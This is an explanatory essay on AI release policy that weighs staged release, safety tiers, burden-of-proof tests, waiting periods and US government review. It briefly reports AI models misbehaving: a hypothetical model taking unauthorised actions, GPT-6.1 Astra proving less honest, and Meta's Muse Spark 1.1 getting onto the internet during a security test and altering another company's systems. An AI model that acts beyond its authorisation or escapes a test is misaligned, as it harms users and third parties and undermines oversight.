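For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step of a staged release. The steps are the usual ones and include hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines sells and so has a commercial interest in recommending. The developer must justify each step, and the release can be stopped if problems emerge at any point before the weights are public.

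Customers and defenders can start learning to use the model during the early steps, so this approach delays slow benefits less than a complete hold does. Thinking Machines also wants the steps to come quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. But it has not yet said what evidence would justify a step, how to treat uncertainty or what would stop the process, so two developers could follow the principle faithfully and make opposite decisions.

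Özcan and colleagues, writing in 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose that how openly a model is released should depend on its demonstrated safety, not on how it compares with rival models. Their example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and judged to pose a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1 model, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Under a comparative rule, the next developer could cite R1 to justify its own release, whereas a common safety standard would have required both companies to meet the same threshold.

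In this system, government safety institutes would define the thresholds, and a developer would have to present evidence that its model meets them. Most models would stay open. Researchers could apply for approval to download some of the riskier ones, much as they now apply for medical records from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they use a model without receiving its weights. A model could later move to a more open tier if safeguards improved, though Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe to publish.

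The tier for approved researchers is the weakest part of this plan, because one researcher who passes on the files makes the release permanent. The thresholds also do not exist yet, and formal international standards take a long time to write.

To address the problem of slow benefits, Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers who value openness help people adopt existing open-weight models instead of always publishing more powerful ones. A hospital that has not yet learned to use an existing model loses little by waiting for a more powerful one.

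### Put the burden on those who would restrict

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would let developers publish by default. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), a government may block a model only if it has clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
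2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, without just moving access to another country or another website?

Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or comparably serious harm, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

Buytaert also proposes rules below this threshold. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, hosting sites for checking where files come from, product makers for what a model may do without a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have their own legal duties.

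The two-part test limits only governments. Buytaert's rule would not have required OpenAI to have extraordinary evidence to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The rule favors slow benefits because people can start using a model at once. A government could reverse a block if the evidence changed, but it could not reverse a publication it had wrongly allowed.

That makes the demand for clear evidence hard to defend in the worst cases. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model would enable a novice to start a pandemic. That is not clear evidence, but few people would accept the risk for earlier publication. Buytaert recognises that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restriction, yet the test requires the same certainty whether or not a release can be undone.

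Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) for making the strongest hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Saxe thinks they also have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with older methods. Saxe would therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict access.

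Saxe also wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models. Otherwise, businesses in democratic countries may come to rely on Chinese models that run commands on their servers, which Saxe considers a much greater danger than the help attackers would get from the American weights. But this argument only supports publishing American models that match the best Chinese ones, because a matching model would give businesses an alternative and give attackers little they didn't already have.

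Saxe wrote on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the autumn attacks. The later evidence is mixed. The number of exploited flaws rose much less than the number of published ones, which fits Saxe's view that AI mostly improves existing methods of attack. But organisations still install fixes slowly, which weakens the claim that defenders will benefit most.

Saxe argues that defenders should start as early as possible because they need time to put new tools to use. A provider can correct a mistake with a hosted model by blocking abusers, but Saxe offers no equivalent for published weights. The argument covers only hacking, so it has little bearing on biological weapons.

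### Two models under the five rules

Suppose a developer tests a new hosted model on 1,000 tasks, and in 12 of them the model takes an action its user had not authorised. The previous model did so in 8. A gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two models were equally reliable.

A second developer has a finished model that builds exploits better than any model people can download, and about as well as closed models from three months ago. The developer wants to publish the weights. A foreign rival will probably publish a similar model in four months.

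| Rule | Hosted model with a doubtful result | Open-weight model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards must match capability | Hold it and run more tests | Keep the weights private until a safeguard survives fine-tuning |
| Most open option the evidence supports | Give a limited group monitored access | Host it, and reconsider when similar weights appear |
| Extraordinary evidence before blocking | The government does not intervene; the developer may still hold it | The government does not intervene |
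| Release widely with monitoring | Release it and watch for abuse | Publish, especially if the rival is Chinese |
| Tiers of demonstrated safety | Not covered, as the tiers concern weights | Give approved researchers copies and others a sandbox |

The disagreement about the hosted model matters less than it seems, because more testing would soon settle the doubt. If the true rates are 12 and 8 in 1,000, running about 10,000 tasks on each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many. A short hold would do users little harm. So would a small trial, unless the unauthorised actions do irreversible damage, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file. The provider would have to monitor the model's actions as well as watch for abusive users, because in this case the user has done nothing wrong.

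Comparing the new model with the previous one can also mislead. At a million tasks a day, the new model would take 12,000 unauthorised actions and the old one 8,000. Withholding the new model would prevent at most 4,000 unauthorised actions a day, because the old model, which nobody has questioned, would still take 8,000.

Publishing the open-weight model now would give attackers who have no substitute four extra months with it, while holding it back would deprive hospitals and researchers of their own copies for the same four months. Under Buytaert's test, building exploits would probably not count as catastrophic unless it threatened something like a country's power supply. Even if it did count, the government would have to show that a four-month delay would meaningfully reduce the danger. That reduction depends on whether defenders use the model in the meantime to find and repair flaws.

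The answer also depends on who is deciding, because governments that jointly blocked such models could gain much more time than the four months one government could gain alone.

### Why developers release too early or hold back too long

A company that releases first can win customers and set the terms for its competitors, while other people bear much of the harm if the model is unsafe. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it by waiting six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

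Companies can also gain by holding back. A model that the public cannot use may still help its developer write code and build the next model, and announcing that it is too dangerous to release is good advertising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is sceptical of Anthropic's call in June for companies to slow or pause development, because the company had filed for a stock market listing days earlier. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's November essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a serious loss.

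Amodei hopes to create what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff and its competitors then copy the practice. He asks new employees who turned down other companies to tell those companies which practice made them choose Anthropic. This can work for practices that outsiders can see, but a recruit cannot easily judge whether a cancelled model was dangerous or merely disappointing.

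Employees know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, and some disagree with their employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of one-off decisions by individual companies. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes one form this might take. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. Each resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. A careful company would then lose less ground to its competitors, but the scheme depends on each company reporting its own failures,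 which it has a reason to hide.

### Fixed waiting periods

A law could instead make every developer wait a set time before releasing a model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, argues that this can backfire. It models companies that can improve their products by developing them longer but gain by releasing first. Because others bear some of the harm from an unsafe release, the companies all release earlier than would be best for society. A mandatory delay shifts their race to the earlier announcement, and a model's quality is already fixed when it is announced.

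Suppose a company would normally finish a model on 1 June and release it that day. A new law requires a 90-day wait between announcing a model and releasing it. To avoid falling behind a rival, the company announces the model on 3 March, stops work on it, and still releases it on 1 June, with 90 days less work in it.

This result depends on the model staying the same during the wait, but real developers can change it. Z.ai planned to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards during its two-week hold, and Anthropic trained a new classifier while the US government kept Claude Fable 5 offline. The assumption is more realistic if regulators must test the exact version the public will receive, because each change might then restart the wait.

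Treating quality as a single thing that improves with time is also risky. Developers expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be more capable than its predecessor, and it turned out to be less honest. A company racing to announce might cut safety work first, which would make the preprint's warning more serious, or it might announce a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. A delay can also protect people without any change to the model, by giving them time to install fixes.

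Minimum quality standards fare better in the preprint's model, where they can produce the best outcome for society. That supports basing rules on safeguards or safety tiers rather than on a fixed number of days. But the regulator must be able to measure safety well enough to set the standard, and companies may learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer. Voluntary commitments can also work in the model if competitors can observe and believe them.

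Fixed waits can also slow the cycle in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of these waits. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

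### The US review programme and its gap

By August 2026 the US government had a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of new models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls like those that shut down Fable 5. The government has published little about the programme, but the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and thinks the campaign went too far.

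MacCarthy agrees that banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after the model became publicly available. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this does not excuse testing it less thoroughly.

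Opponents reply that reviewing safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them from a downloaded model. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This answer is weak because the provider of a closed model can detect the fine-tuning and withdraw the fine-tuned model. A better reason to include open-weight models is that a review before publication is the last chance to prevent a mistake. The reviewers would have to remove the safeguards and test the model without them.

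MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. Critics say such a ban would stop only law-abiding American users, since anyone abroad could still download the weights. MacCarthy responds that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach many of those companies. A ban would therefore make a dangerous model harder to get, though not impossible. To extend the ban's reach, MacCarthy suggests requiring every model, open or closed, to comply before it can enter the American market, and using that requirement in safety talks with China.

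Opinions differ on who should run such reviews. Amodei has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. In his November essay, he also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Anthropic has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture this access. Such evaluators could see evidence that a company would not publish, but the company would still make the release decision unless the law gave them a veto.

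Barez, who wants independent oversight, also worries that companies could shape the rules for their own benefit. Buytaert worries that only the largest laboratories could afford to comply. A reviewer could reduce this problem by examining only the most capable models and paying for the tests with public money. Small developers with models like Inkling, which is well behind the frontier, would then have little to do to comply.
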